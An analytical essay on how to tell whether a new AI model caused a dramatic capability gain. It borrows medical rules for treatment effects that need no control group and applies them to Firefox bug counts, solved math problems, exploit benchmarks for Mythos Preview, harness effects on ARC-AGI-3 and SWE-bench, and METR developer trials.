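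Anthropic's earlier figures give some idea of the gap between code volume and output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that when the company polled 130 of its research staff, their median estimate was about four times as much output. The comparison is rough, because people are not very good at estimating their own productivity and the researchers polled may work differently from the typical engineer. The Decoder described the real productivity gain as unclear.

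The ratio then rose from eight to over 45 in a single quarter. This more than fivefold jump may be real, but its size is a good reason to check that the unit stayed the same. The spring figure counted lines merged, while reports of the autumn figure refer to code contributed. If "contributed" includes code that never reached the main codebase, part of the jump comes from the change in definition.

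LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports another figure from the filing, that Claude now writes 90% of the code. If engineers wrote the other 10% by hand, each would be writing about 4.5 times as much as in 2024, in addition to directing and reviewing Claude's work. On that assumption, Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the amount of handwritten code per engineer to have stayed level. Anthropic's "over 90%" allows for that, but the amount could also have stayed level at a lower share if the count includes a lot of code generated by other tools.

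A company can be sued for false statements in a filing like this, so the number is probably right under Anthropic's own definition. The filing still needs careful reading because the company was also selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, and a steep rise in code per engineer makes that plan look closer to success.

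A reader can divide the 45 in the same way as the 12.3, again with invented factors. If Claude's code is twice as long as an engineer's for the same job, extra computing triples the amount of code, and new products raise it by half, those three account for a factor of 9. That leaves a factor of 5 for the better models and harness together.

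## When an effect is large enough to need no control group

Uncertainty about harness, effort and focus matters less as the total increase grows. If those changes together account for a factor of 9, they explain most of a twelvefold increase, but a thousandfold increase would still leave a factor of more than 100 to attribute to the model. Doctors similarly did not wait for randomised trials before accepting insulin for diabetes and defibrillation for a heart that has stopped pumping, because nothing else could plausibly have produced such a change.

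*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) examines how large an effect has to be to need no control group. It describes the treatment's effect as a signal and what would have happened to the patient anyway as background noise.

### Three examples and a rule

A child came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother covered the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, which dislodged the bead in less than ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues divide the rate of success during the treatment by the rate before it:

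rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

Using 0.5 instead of zero avoids dividing by zero and allows for the possibility that the bead came out by itself. If the blowing had done nothing, the chance of the bead coming out in those ten seconds would have been about 1 in 720.

People tend to report successes, so a single case report probably makes the technique look better than it is. The researchers found only one published series, with 15 successes in 19 children, and thought this was enough to recommend the technique without a randomised trial.

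Their second example is a port-wine stain, a birthmark that hardly changes after childhood. If a stain stays the same for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the rate ratio is 80. But ten years contain only 40 periods of three months, so the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 40, much higher than for the bead. For anyone who still doubts that the stain changed, Glasziou and colleagues suggest photographing it every three months and asking examiners who don't know the dates to pick the picture taken after treatment.

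The third is fundoplication, an operation for severe heartburn in which a surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet. In one series, 95% of patients had abnormal test results before the operation and 5% afterwards. The exact figures give a ratio of 22 (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 49). Glasziou and colleagues conclude that the operation obviously works, but that only randomised trials can show whether it works better than drugs.

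They derive a rule of thumb from these examples. The rate ratio should be above 10, to deal with bias, and the conventional probability of getting such a difference by chance should be below 0.01.

A short calculation shows why a ratio of 10 is hard to get from bias alone. Suppose fit patients are three times as likely to recover as frail ones, and 80% of the treated patients are fit but only 20% of the untreated ones. Even if the treatment is useless, the treated group will do better:

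(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.9

A fairly strong confounder, such as patients' fitness, roughly doubles the recovery rate. For fitness alone to multiply the rate by 10, fit patients would have to be at least ten times as likely to recover as frail ones, even if every treated patient were fit and every untreated one frail. The observational studies that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy had ratios of around 2, so they would have failed a test that required a ratio of 10.

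The ratio means little unless doctors can predict what would happen without treatment. A port-wine stain stays as it is and a cataract gets worse, so an improvement in either stands out. A cold goes away by itself, eczema comes and goes, and a stroke may never happen, so a good outcome in one patient proves very little. The effect should also appear quickly compared with the usual course of the disease.

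*Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* goes further, arguing that if a large enough randomised trial failed to confirm a dramatic effect, the trial would be wrong. That is reasonable for defibrillators, but it assumes the effect really is dramatic, and many effects that look dramatic at first are not.

### How very large effects hold up

McCulloch, who helped devise the rule, later worked on a study of whether very large effects in randomised trials hold up in further testing. The team searched Cochrane's database of systematic reviews for trials in which one group did at least five times better than the other and which were followed by a large trial. They found only 44, and in 19 of those cases the large trial found no significant effect in the same direction.

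The team then looked for a stricter threshold. McCulloch reports in *The role of randomised trials in surgery* that the rule became fully reliable only when the ratio reached 20, and that only four trials in the database met that standard. Four successes are weak support for any threshold, because a rule that was right only half the time would still get all four right one time in 16.

This was an unfairly harsh test of Glasziou and colleagues' rule, because many of the trials were tiny and the team had accepted any result with a P-value below 0.05. When the P-value was below 0.001, large trials confirmed 19 of 21 results. The search also left out the treatments that most plainly work, since nobody runs a second randomised trial of them. Still, the test shows that a high ratio from a small study is not enough.

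In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) measured how much very large effects shrink when later trials are added. They counted an effect as very large if its odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, was 5 or more. In nearly 10% of comparisons, the first published trial found a significant effect of that size. When they pooled those trials with later ones on the same question, 90% of the effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. The pooled figure includes the first trial, so the later trials alone would probably show a larger fall.

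An odds ratio of 4.20 is still a big effect, so the benefit in many of the first trials was real but exaggerated. But only 46 of the 500 topics that Pereira and colleagues examined closely kept a very large effect with strong statistical support, and none of those concerned deaths. In the whole database, they found one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing.

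The shrinkage is mostly due to regression to the mean. A measured result combines the true effect with luck. If you select the most extreme results, many will have been inflated by good luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the next study, so the repeats come out closer to average.

Suppose that in a short test, an old tool finds two bugs on average and a new one finds four. In about 10% of such tests, the old tool will find at least one bug and the new tool will find at least five times as many. If developers publish only those tests, readers will see a ratio of 5 or more for a tool whose real ratio is 2. In a test ten times as long, a ratio that high occurs only about 0.3% of the time.

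Lumley (2012) writes in *Use this new treatment while it still works* that a treatment that does very well in its first trial was probably lucky as well as effective. Peto and colleagues warned in 1976 that if journals publish only trials with large differences, the first few reports of a treatment will almost always overestimate its benefit, even if the benefit is real. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found the same pattern during the pandemic. Small trials gave odds ratios about 15% more favourable than large ones did, and about 19% more favourable if they came out before the first large trial.

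Some effects are still large after allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for a particular type of rectal cancer. The tumours disappeared in all of the first 12 patients, without surgery or chemotherapy. With only 12 patients, the true response rate could be as low as 74%. But tumours like these almost never disappear untreated, so even 74% would be a dramatic effect. The response rate doesn't establish whether patients live as long as they would after standard treatment.

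Regulators seem to use a threshold close to Glasziou and colleagues' figure. In *When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, Djulbegovic, Razavi and Hozo analysed 134 drugs and devices that American and European regulators had approved without a randomised comparison. They treated each approval as a signal-detection problem, in which the regulator has to tell a real effect from noise. Regulators appeared to consider the evidence sufficient when the new treatment did about ten times better than the historical control. This is weaker support for a threshold of ten than it might seem, because regulators can be wrong about what evidence is sufficient.

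Companies can also choose a threshold to suit a result they already have. *Threshold‐crossing* proposes that a company planning a study without a control group should agree on the required effect with the regulator beforehand and later publish the reasons for choosing it. An AI developer could similarly announce, before a search for flaws begins, how many would count as a dramatic improvement.

### Why Firefox's ratio of 12.3 is not enough

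The rise from 22 Firefox bugs to 271 narrowly passes both parts of the rule. If each bug were an independent event, the ratio would still be between about 8 and 19 after allowing for random variation, so chance alone can't explain the increase.

The Firefox baseline is much weaker than those in the medical examples. The birthmark had not changed for ten years, but the figure of 22 comes from one two-week search. The number of security fixes in Firefox was also already rising before the second round.

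A bigger problem is that the threshold of 10 depends on how strong confounders usually are in medicine. A software team with enough money can run 100 times as many searches as it did last month, whereas no hospital gives one group of patients 100 times as much nursing as another. Even with diminishing returns, the extra searches could have a larger effect than almost any confounder in medicine. In an AI case study, the ratio therefore has to be well above what the harness, effort and focus could plausibly have produced together. Readers can't work out that figure from the counts Mozilla published.

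### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

An example from mathematics has a much larger ratio and a steadier baseline. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted how many of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved, whether by people or AI systems. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had more than four.

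Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year. The earlier total was at most 31 in 34 years, or 0.91 a year, so the rate rose by a factor of at least

64 / 0.91 ≈ 70

An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives a similar baseline. It used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate how long notable problems stay open. The times fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so an open problem has roughly the same chance of being solved in any year, however old it is. Mathematicians would solve about 0.7 out of 100 open problems in the first year. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the estimate, but the estimated rate is roughly constant, as the rule on dramatic effects requires.

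The ratio stays above 10 under much less favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Earlier rate per year | Rate in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1992 to 2025 | 0.91 | 64 | 70 |
| AI Impacts' half-life of 100 years | 0.69 | 64 | 92 |
| Best earlier year | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Only half of the 32 count as resolved | 0.91 | 32 | 35 |
| The 32 represent two years of work released together | 0.91 | 16 | 18 |

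Ranking problems by mentions might also leave out some early solutions, since people may stop discussing a problem once someone solves it. But lowering the ratio to 10 would take about 218 solutions from 1992 to 2025, more than twice the number of problems on the list.

Luck is also a poor explanation. At the record rate of four a year, you would expect two solutions in six months. If solutions were independent, the chance of 32 or more would be far below one in a trillion. They are not fully independent, because a single new method can settle several problems. But even if the 32 came from only eight separate breakthroughs, the chance of eight or more would be about 0.001, still below 0.01.

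### Whether attention could explain the jump

Perhaps many of these problems only needed a serious attempt, and nobody made one until 2026. Attention has certainly increased. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release alone. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* lets anyone with an AI agent choose a problem from its list and submit a proof for a computer to check. At one point it showed 75 agents working on 71 problems.

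Neglect is a poor explanation for the results on the 100 most-discussed problems, which are on the list because mathematicians kept writing about them. Some had also carried large cash prizes for years. Human attention could account for even the smallest ratio in the table only if mathematicians had put about 16 times as much work into these problems as in an earlier year, with proportional returns, and there are not enough mathematicians to do that. Neglect might explain some results on obscure questions. The ten problems in OpenAI's August collection had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, which could mean that they were very hard or that few people were trying.

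The extra attention came mainly from AI systems. If the claim is that AI as a whole caused the jump, that attention is part of the cause, because pointing thousands of agents at these problems would have been useless if they couldn't do mathematics. If the claim is that a particular new model caused the jump, the number of agents and the amount of computing they used are confounders, as they are for Firefox.

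The amount of computing was modest in at least one case. Leech and colleagues report that each result in OpenAI's October release took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 problems would have needed about 12,000 hours, which one mathematician works in under seven years. An hour of computing isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, and one of the release's most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure that probably took much more computing. Even so, the total is tiny compared with the time mathematicians have spent on open problems, so more hours alone can't explain the jump.

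There is also direct evidence of what caused many of the solutions, since an AI-written proof carries evidence of its origin, like the kidney stone made of the drug. The earlier rate suggests that people would probably have solved at most one of the problems in those six months anyway. Together, these make a strong case, without any control group, that AI as a whole caused most of the jump.

"AI as a whole" includes the people who use it. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem of all, on 20 November while working with the company's internal Claude models. The count can't separate an expert's contribution from the model's, and it doesn't show what mathematicians who lack Alpöge's skill or access to such models could achieve with AI.

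### Why the jump can't be credited to one vendor

OpenAI can claim a large part of the recent progress. Leech and colleagues note that its October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. A natural way to divide the progress among vendors would be to count the solutions each one published.

That would measure who published the solutions, not how many would have been missing without a given vendor. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes a case where the two differ. In late November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that computer scientists regard as a warm-up for P versus NP. Hours later, OpenAI released its own proof.

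Anthropic settled the conjecture without OpenAI's help, and if OpenAI found its proof independently, it would have done the same that week. Each company then sped up the result by a few hours at most, although AI as a whole ended a wait of more than 40 years. Giving Anthropic full credit because it published first would greatly overstate how much depended on its model, and splitting the credit equally would be arbitrary.

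The same difficulty applies to successive models from one company. The six months cover several models, used with different harnesses and amounts of computing, so the combined ratio could be 70 even if the latest model brought only a small gain.

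## Published comparisons that held the tools fixed

In 2026 several groups compared an old model with a new one and came close to holding the harness, effort and targets fixed. Anthropic included two such comparisons in the April post announcing that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes open-source software. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects. Carlini and colleagues grade the worst crash the model produces on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program.

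| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

This test has a fixed number of attempts and older models to compare with, both of which the OpenBSD search lacked. At the lower tiers, the new model did a little more than twice as well as the old ones. At the top tier, it succeeded on ten separate, fully patched targets, while the old models had no success.

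Mythos Preview reached the top tier ten times and Opus 4.6 never did, which is unlikely to be luck. If the two models had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all ten successes going to Mythos Preview would be (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. But the size of the advantage is very uncertain. If Mythos Preview were only 2.2 times as likely to succeed, it would get all ten about one time in 40, and the true ratio could also be in the hundreds. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is also a low rate, one in 700.

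Giving each model the same number of runs doesn't quite equalize effort, because a new model may work longer on each run or cost more per hour. Carlini and colleagues give no costs for this test, so a company can't tell which model finds more for the same money. Anthropic also built the test, ran it and graded the results.

### 181 successes from a few bugs

The second comparison began with bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. In the original work, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the task into a benchmark, on which Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

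According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model, each model received crashes in 50 categories and had five trials starting from each category, or 250 in all, under the same settings. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of its 250 trials. Because all the models worked on the same old version of the browser, earlier searches could not have left the later model with harder bugs, as they did with curl.

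According to the system card, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. The 250 trials were therefore close to 250 repeats of one task, which makes the ratio of about 90 less comparable to medicine's dramatic effects than it looks.

Statisticians allow for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size. If n trials fall into groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then

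effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 250 trials formed two groups of 125, one for each bug, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size would be 250 / 63, or about four. The correlation is invented, but any substantial value gives an effective sample size far below 250.

Anthropic checked how much the two bugs mattered by removing them and repeating the test. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the system card's charts, gives these figures:

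| Share of trials | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs, full success | About 0% | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| All bugs, full or partial | 4.4% | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Without the two bugs, full success | 0.8% | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Without the two bugs, full or partial | 12.0% | 7.6% | 85.2% |

Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. It was still ahead of the others and made partial progress just as often as before, so the advantage is real. But someone who expected it to exploit seven in ten of a browser's bugs would be badly wrong. Anthropic's own summary is more useful than the figure of 181. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

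In the repeated runs, Mythos Preview kept picking out and exploiting the same two bugs, so its success on them was not a fluke. The OpenBSD search left open whether its success there was a fluke.

Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model recognised them as the best candidates, spent its time on them and failed. Without them, it explored more widely. A model's score can therefore depend on which other targets are in the test.

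The benchmark also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so none of the 181 successes was an attack on Firefox as people use it.

The gap between models was much smaller on CyberGym, another test in the same system card, in which a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description of each. With one attempt per flaw, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, a ratio of 1.2. A ceiling effect may explain some of the small gap, since a score of 0.67 can't rise by more than half. The known flaws may also have been in the training data.

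### Benchmarks from outside the company

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on two new academic benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the first, ExploitBench. It has 41 patched flaws from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a program scores the results without any human or AI judge.

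All the models used the same harness and could take up to 300 turns. Each model tried every flaw three times in each of two versions of the test, one of which added prompts to manage the turn budget. Mythos Preview achieved full success on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any flaw with this harness. One rival succeeded on two flaws with its developer's own harness, so part of the gap depended on the tools. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself but gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

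The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws and a two-hour time limit. Each model ran in the harness its developer recommended. Both Claude models used Claude Code, so the comparison between them holds the harness fixed, but comparisons between different companies' models do not.

| What counts as a success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the intended flaw | 15 | 157 | 10.5 |
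| Exploiting any flaw | 36 | 226 | 6.3 |

The same runs give a ratio 40% lower under the looser rule. The strict rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model can exploit a given flaw. The looser rule is better for someone worried about attacks, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. A time limit also favors fast models, since a model that works twice as fast can try twice as much in two hours.

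Cheng and colleagues also updated SCONE-bench, a test Anthropic had helped to develop, in which models try to steal simulated funds from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). They used only 12 contracts, all with exploits reported after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. Mythos Preview took $35 million in the simulation, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. The dollar total depends heavily on the few most valuable contracts.

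Such tests can go out of date within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench for a model released in September. According to Willison, the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. Because the newer model reached the maximum score, the test can't show how well it would have done on harder flaws. On ExploitGym, where higher scores were still possible, the newer model scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%.

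ExploitBench shows that Mythos Preview can be compared directly with earlier models on at least part of the work. Some people doubted that a fair comparison was possible. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that worked with Mythos Preview, called it a different kind of tool and preferred to describe what it could do.

Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on most security benchmarks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that those benchmarks measure general hacking or work with known bugs, not the discovery and exploitation of unknown ones. This is a fair objection, known in GRADE as indirectness, but it also applies in part to ExploitBench, which the post counts as a good measure. ExploitBench gives the model both the flawed program and the patch that repairs it, so it measures exploitation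 but not discovery.

### Small models and an isolated flaw

In April 2026, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, published Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a reply to the Mythos Preview announcement. Fort tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. He gave them only the function that contained the flaw, with some context about where the data came from, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which costs $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model.

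Mythos Preview had a harder task than the models Fort tested, because it wasn't told which function to read, and a large codebase may have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort gave each model only the function known to contain a serious flaw, with a prompt that encouraged it to find one. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The published tables have no result for Mythos Preview on the isolated function.

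Fort answers that a good harness narrows the search automatically, and Anthropic's harness does give each agent a single file to focus on. But it sends agents to many files, most of which have no serious flaw, so the model also has to recognise when there is nothing to report.

Fort's first test of the FreeBSD flaw could not measure this, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight too. After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired function as a negative control, a sample known to be free of the flaw, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called the check "a very fair test" and ran the flawed and repaired functions through several models, three times each.

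| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised the repaired version as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The six models found the flaw every time but gave a false alarm on 12 of the 18 repaired samples. At that rate, a search of 1,000 functions with one real flaw would produce about 667 reports, 666 of them false. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, since a repaired function still looks a lot like a flawed one, but even a tenth of the measured rate would produce about 67 false reports for every real one.

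Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and three correct answers are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. It also failed another of Fort's tests by calling harmless code critically vulnerable. On that test, several small models beat larger and more expensive ones.

Fort's results also depended on the choice of flaw. On the older, subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the whole explanation. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

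Fort's data support the claim that cheap models can spot some serious flaws once something else has found the right place to look. This is useful to anyone building a harness, but it is narrower than the headline claim that the system matters more than the model. Supporting that claim would require testing cheap models and Mythos Preview in the same full search. The headline claim also favours AISLE, which sells a system and doesn't train its own frontier model. To its credit, AISLE published the transcripts and added the unflattering result to its own post.

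### One model, two harnesses

A comparison can also hold the model fixed and change the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now tests some models with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

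Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, respectively. These gains of about 30 and 48 points came without any change to either model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks.

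| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the adapted harness, partly because the adapted scores were already close to the ceiling. A reader who saw only the standard-harness results would think that the model needed a lot of computing, when it mostly needed to retain its own reasoning. At maximum effort, the adapted run also cost about a third less, at $17,332 instead of $26,098.

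Comparisons between models can also mislead when the harness differs. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 percentage points. Switching GPT-6 to the adapted harness adds the other 37. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because most of the rise came with the new model.

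That division assumes the model changed first and the harness second. Reversing the order would require a score for GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapted harness on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) has the closest figure, but it is for the public set of games, which gives different scores. On that set, keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

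OpenAI argued that its settings match how people use its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. A single harness can suit one company's model better than another's. Letting each company choose its own harness removes that problem, but the scores then reflect the company's engineering as well as its model.

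The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 Astra leads 100% to 97.72%.

Other companies have used such gaps to promote their tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's 99.95% in the company's own harness with the model's official score of 30.16%. The difference measures the harness's effect only if both scores come from the same set of games.

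### Crossing several models with several harnesses

Running every model in every harness lets researchers separate the model's effect from the harness's and see whether each depends on the other. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did this with five models and three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Each model had three attempts at every question. Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The results were the opposite on the harder questions, where the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more structured harnesses.

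That supports the idea that Mozilla's harness may have helped Mythos Preview more than it would have helped Opus 4.6. It also means a test in a simple harness could understate the difference between an old model and a new one. The pattern did not hold for every company's models, so a team can't assume it will hold for its own.

Estimates of how much the harness matters vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. It contrasts gaps like this with the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful advances in models.

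*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of that benchmark, found a much smaller effect. Across 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Even such small shares can reflect useful differences. If about half of all runs succeeded, models would typically differ by about 8 percentage points in success rate, and harnesses by about 3.

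The harness had more influence on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. For a second model, GLM-5.3, the harness made almost no difference.

These results are consistent if most of the harnesses in that study already gave the models what they needed. Replacing one competent programming harness with another may then change little, whereas ARC-AGI-3's standard harness removed the reasoning that OpenAI's models rely on. The three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* may also have been unusually similar, which would reduce the model's share.

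Small studies can't settle how much the harness affects a model's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models through several harnesses on 15 customer service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. But when the researchers reran one combination of model and harness unchanged, the score moved from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. They therefore presented the results as rough estimates and did not test them for significance.

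### When people use the tool

In all these tests the AI worked alone. When people work with an AI tool, their skill and choice of tasks also affect the result, and researchers can account for both by randomising. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of this kind in 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, so each developer worked under both conditions, as in a crossover trial. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

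The 19% slowdown is out of date, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Their mistaken belief that the tools had sped them up is still relevant, because the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in 2026 was also their own estimate.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described its problems in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier, but considered the new data weak evidence of how much.

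The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and random assignment could not correct for this. Timing tasks had also become harder because some developers now ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited.

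METR decided to change the design. Developers would have less reason to refuse a trial comparing an old model with a new one, because they would have AI for every task.

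## What a minimal controlled comparison requires

Most published results can't be used to separate a model's contribution from that of its harness, because nobody has run the model in a second harness. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software. The runs covered 111 models, counting each undisclosed model separately, and 93 of them appeared in only one harness.

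Software engineers had this problem long before AI agents. In *Design and Analysis in Software Engineering*, Pfleeger (1994) explained that to test whether a new programming language makes a team more productive, the team has to change the language and keep everything else the same, including the programmers' experience, their tools and the kind of program. This means building the same program more than once, which Pfleeger warned may be too expensive. A company that can't control who uses the new language has to settle for a case study.

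*DESMET* (Kitchenham, Linkman and Law, 1997) describes a project backed by the British government that identified nine ways to evaluate software tools and methods. The project produced detailed guidelines for three of them: formal experiments, quantitative case studies, and feature analysis, which scores a tool against a list of wanted features. *Empirical Paradigm* (Kitchenham, 2007) argues that researchers had put too much weight on experiments, because laboratory tasks are unlike the work software engineers do in industry.

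Cost and realism are smaller obstacles with AI agents. Having an agent search the same code again costs only the computing, and the code can be a company's real product. For example, a company might use agents to look for security bugs in its own server software and want to know how much a new model would help.

### Writing the claim first

The company should start by writing down the claim it hopes to make, with blanks for the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for trials on people. Adapted to a test of models, it might read:

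> Replacing [old model] with [new model] in [version of the harness], with [budget per run], changed [outcome] on [version of the code] by [estimate and confidence interval]. Claims about other code, harnesses or budgets need more evidence.

According to the guidelines, a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond its evidence. The rise from 22 to 271 bugs found in Firefox doesn't fit because the two models ran in different harnesses. If the company fills in everything except the estimate before the first run, it can't switch to a more flattering claim later.

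### Freezing the code and crossing the models with the harnesses

Every run should search the same frozen version of the code. This prevents depletion, which made the curl scan so hard to judge, and ensures that no run has more bugs to find than another. The current version is usually a better choice than an old one, because a newer model's training data may include the old version's published bugs. Engineers can still fix urgent bugs in the live product while the agents search the frozen copy without internet access.

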